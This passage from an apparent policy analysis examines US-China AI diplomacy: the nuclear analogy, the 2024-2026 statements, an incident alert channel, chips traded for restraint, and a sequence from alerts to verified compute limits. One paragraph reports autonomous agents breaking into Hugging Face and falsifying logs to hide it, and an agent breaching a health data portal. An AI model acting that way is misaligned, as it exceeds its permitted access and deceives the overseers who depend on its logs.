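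The MIRI draft borrows heavily from nuclear treaties and compares its cap on training to the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. But other countries can estimate the size of an underground explosion from its seismic waves, whereas a training run produces no signal that reveals its size so directly.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many warn against copying nuclear institutions directly. A few suppliers control chips, as with uranium, but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, which nobody can do with a stolen bomb. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. AI also changes faster than international bodies usually act.

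Some of these differences matter less for an agreement based on chips. Mauricio Baker argues in a 2023 study, discussed by Hatz, that verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Hardware verification would not help much against a small team developing better algorithms, so the research limits are probably the weakest part of the MIRI bundle.

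The most important difference may be political. Governments negotiated about nuclear weapons after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima, but they do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. The United States and China are not yet in that position with AI. Boudreaux and colleagues also conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The MIRI draft avoids that mistake with China because it would halt both powers, but countries without a seat on the council could still see it as a plan to keep the two leaders in charge.

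## Narrow steps on AI between governments

The American and Chinese governments have adopted almost nothing from the comprehensive drafts. Between 2024 and 2026 they agreed on four things, none of which limits what anyone may build: a sentence about nuclear weapons, a series of talks, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

### What the two governments have agreed

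The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade.

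In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made this restraint conditional on the other's, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A government gives up little by promising what it already intends to do. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an officer is making a decision or just confirming a machine's recommendation. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government.

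In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks on AI but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Trump and Xi accepted it in Washington later that week.

According to the White House, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only the far more capable systems that the MIRI draft would prevent. China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety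 channel* reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might let the drone choose once a general had approved the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that neither government has explained which it means. The autonomous weapons text that experts agreed in Geneva is more specific, since it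 discusses limits on targets, area and duration.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it, because the sentence does not mention weapons.

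| Step | American account | Chinese account | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi affirmed the same principle | Verification, legal force |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits; Bessent also expects to discuss testing before release | Talks on risks and benefits | A shared public agenda, any duty to act on the results |
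| Incident channel, September 2026 | Direct alerts about serious incidents | A way to communicate about AI incidents | Alert threshold, named staff, rules for responding, legal force |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | AI in general stays under human control | Written text, a definition of involvement, verification, legal force |

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may accept rules between two countries that he would reject in a worldwide treaty.

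The dialogue was due to meet by November, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a separate date. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs may dominate that meeting, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

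### What an alert channel could do

Recent accidents are the best argument for starting with alerts. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was a US attack. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation.

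Neither government has to trust the other much to accept a warning, and neither gives up any weapons or computing power by sending one. But the channel needs more than the 1963 hotline did, because private companies run most advanced AI systems and a government may not know that an accident has happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. He also expects running the channel to require dedicated technical staff.

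The threshold is hard to set. Suppose American AI systems cause 1,000 incidents a year on foreign computers, and ten of them could pass for an attack. A rule that catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 percent of the others would produce about 59 alerts, and fewer than one in six would be serious. Officials might start to ignore them. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would be easier to recognise than a dangerous capability.

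A government that sends an alert may also reveal which of its companies lost control of a system or which of its defences failed, and a rival could use that information. A government might therefore report only the accidents it expects the other side to discover anyway.

### Whether small steps keep larger ones possible

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical methods, with no concessions on either side. Experts would compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and each government would adopt whatever it found useful. If one government lost interest, the other would still have better tests. The governments would consider red lines and limits on releasing models only after the exchange had built some trust.

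Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued for more ambitious safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. But he told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship could support. If he is right, insisting on those constraints now would probably produce no agreement.

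Exchanges that require no sacrifice build little trust. As the starting-small example showed, a partner who intends to cheat later has no reason to reveal it when the stakes are small. If a government shares a test for faulty code, the other side learns almost nothing about whether that government would stop a profitable training run. It learns somewhat more if the government reports an embarrassing accident.

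Opponents of narrow steps also fear that talks will replace limits. A president who can point to "joint guardrails" may more easily resist demands for a pause, even if the guardrails restrict nothing. There is little sign of this so far. After the Shenzhen meeting, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, still called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and few campaigners are likely to see an alert channel as a solution.

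But even a small drop in the chance of a later agreement could outweigh the benefit of a narrow step. Suppose an alert channel provides 2 percent of the benefit of verified limits, and the chance of agreeing on limits is 5 percent a year. On the same simple assumptions as for partial treaties, the channel would do more harm than good if it reduced that chance below 4.9 percent. Raising the chance to 6 percent would shorten the average wait from 20 years to under 17, which would be worth far more than the alerts. The value of the first step therefore depends mostly on how it affects later negotiations.

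### The speed objection

Those later negotiations may take too long. In three of the four earlier cases, governments took 19 to 33 years to go from a first agreement to a larger one, and even the quickest, Iran, took 20 months.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability. At that rate, the computation needed halves about every seven and a half months and falls by a factor of six over 20 months. It fell by a factor of nine over the two years between the nuclear statement and the Shenzhen meeting. Over 19 years the factor would exceed a billion, which mainly shows that it would be unwise to assume such a trend will last.

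The objection is strongest against limits written as fixed numbers. If diplomats chose a threshold for training computation at the start of a 20-month negotiation, developers could stay under it at the end and still build a model that would have needed six times as much computation at the start. An alert rule based on harm would stay useful for longer, because a hospital losing power is a serious incident whichever model caused it.

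Governments can also move faster than the averages suggest. American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the INF Treaty came within ten months of Gorbachev dropping his condition about missile defence. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit without a new round of ratification. So a treaty could keep up with a changing technology if its members gave someone the authority to adjust it, although governments that distrust each other will be reluctant to do so.

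The need for speed is a reason to go straight to a comprehensive agreement only if governments can conclude one quickly. The American and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue in May 2026, took four more months to agree on an alert channel, and have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident. Negotiating a cap, a chip register and inspections at once would almost certainly take longer.

### Exchanging chips for restraint

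If talks without concessions cannot produce limits, the obvious concession for the United States is computer chips. But American policy was moving the other way when Trump arrived in Shenzhen. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

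Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for it, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. If so, offering more H200s would do little to persuade China to show restraint. China might want the newer Blackwell chips more, but Trump suggested that the United States could sell those in two or three years, once better ones exist. That offer may also be weak, because chips lose much of their value in that time.

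A more basic difficulty with the exchange is that the same AI chips can train a medical model or a model that a treaty would forbid. The NPT's members also traded civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build bombs, but inspectors could track the uranium. Selling chips without checks on their use would increase the capability that the agreement was supposed to limit.

Delivering chips in instalments would reduce the risk. Suppose the United States promised 100,000 chips in ten equal lots, and delivered each new lot only after inspectors had approved the use of the previous one. If China broke the deal after three lots, it would keep 30,000 chips. That would still be a substantial loss for the United States, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. A first lot of 1,000 chips would take more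 than three years to complete the same run. The first deliveries would therefore have to be small, which would also make them less tempting.

A better trade might be to sell China chips if it allows those chips to be monitored. The link would be substantive in Haas's sense, because the monitoring would make the sale safer. China would still have to let foreigners or foreign equipment into its data centres, and it might prefer to wait for its own chips.

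Some evidence suggests that the United States and China can trade concessions on technology controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both then suspended the measures under their trade truce. But each gave up a recent threat that it could easily revive, which is much easier than giving up research or accepting inspectors.

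Many people in Washington would object to a larger trade. MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering stronger chips in return for Chinese limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They want to keep the dialogue separate from export controls. McGuire agrees, and also wants tighter controls to preserve the American lead. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left the controls out of his September proposal. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, but he faces criticism over his ties to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

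Congress could also undo a deal. Its members are considering a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which one analyst told CNA would probably be a "red line" for China. A president could promise not to tighten the rules himself, but he might not be able to stop Congress from doing so.

### What sceptics say about Chinese compliance

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models and hardware, so slowing everyone else while it sped up would help it catch up.

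Their evidence about China comes mainly from trade agreements, which they say China exploits while avoiding its obligations. That is relevant to how China might treat an AI agreement, but it doesn't establish what China intends. The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems is a stronger point. An American engineer who discovers a secret training run can go to a journalist or a court with much less risk than a Chinese engineer would face, so a violation could be more likely to be detected in the United States even if both countries had the same rules. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a closed state can hide a violation.

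Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing campaign. They acknowledge that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section containing this argument, which they then edited. The argument works well against limits on how people use models, but less well against limits on large training runs, because inspectors can measure the many chips and large amounts of electricity those runs need. The article lists computing time and electricity among the things inspectors cannot usefully check, but gives little reason for including them.

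None of this is a strong objection to alerts. If China failed to report an accident on American computers, the United States would be no worse off than without a channel, as long as it did not treat silence as proof that nothing had happened.

### From alerts to verified limits

A sequence of small steps is useful only if each one supplies something the next requires. One possible order is this:

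| Step | What the governments would do | What they would need before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Make companies report accidents, and pass on those above an agreed threshold | A record of honest reports, including embarrassing ones |
| Shared testing | Exchange methods, then run the same tests on the same model | Matching results and agreement on which abilities are dangerous |
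| Trial inspections | Announce large training runs and open one data centre each | Evidence that inspectors can recognise training without learning secrets |
| Verified limits | Register chips, cap training and check how chips are used | A procedure for changing the cap as methods improve |

Alerts about accidents can provide some evidence of a government's honesty because the other side often discovers the accidents independently. Suppose a government hides half of its accidents at random, and the other side finds five by itself. The chance that the first government had reported all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so a perfect record would be reassuring. It would be less reassuring if the government could guess which accidents the other side would find, so reports of accidents the other side had missed matter most.

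In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would first need a common vocabulary. Triolo told Reuters before the September talks that negotiators might start by defining a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports. Both sides could then test an open-source Chinese model, which American experts can download without asking for access to secrets. If their results differed, they would have to find out why before either could rely on the other's tests. They would also have to withhold some material, since a detailed test of whether a model can help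 make biological weapons can itself be a guide to making them.

Shared tests would help governments decide what to limit, but would not show whether anyone was obeying the limit. To find that out, governments would have to try out inspections, perhaps at a civilian data centre that each side considered unimportant. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic while the host ran a mixture of training and ordinary work, then try to tell the two apart. If they were usually wrong, a cap would be unenforceable, and it would be better to learn this before signing one. Chip sales could begin at this stage, with small deliveries to the data centres under inspection.

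The sequence is most likely to stop after testing and before limits. Governments can share tests and still build whatever they like, but under a cap they would have to give something up. The measures in the 1962 disarmament plan that required sacrifices also came late or never. Successful testing might even reduce interest in a cap if both governments concluded that they could manage the risks without one. It could also increase interest if both saw the same alarming result at the same time.

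Taking the steps in turn would be slow. If each of the first three took two years, limits would begin after six years. By then, if the present trend continued, a given model would need 1/729 of the computation it needs now. Governments can develop ways to inspect a data centre before they have a good record on alerts, and either government could start that work at home without an agreement.
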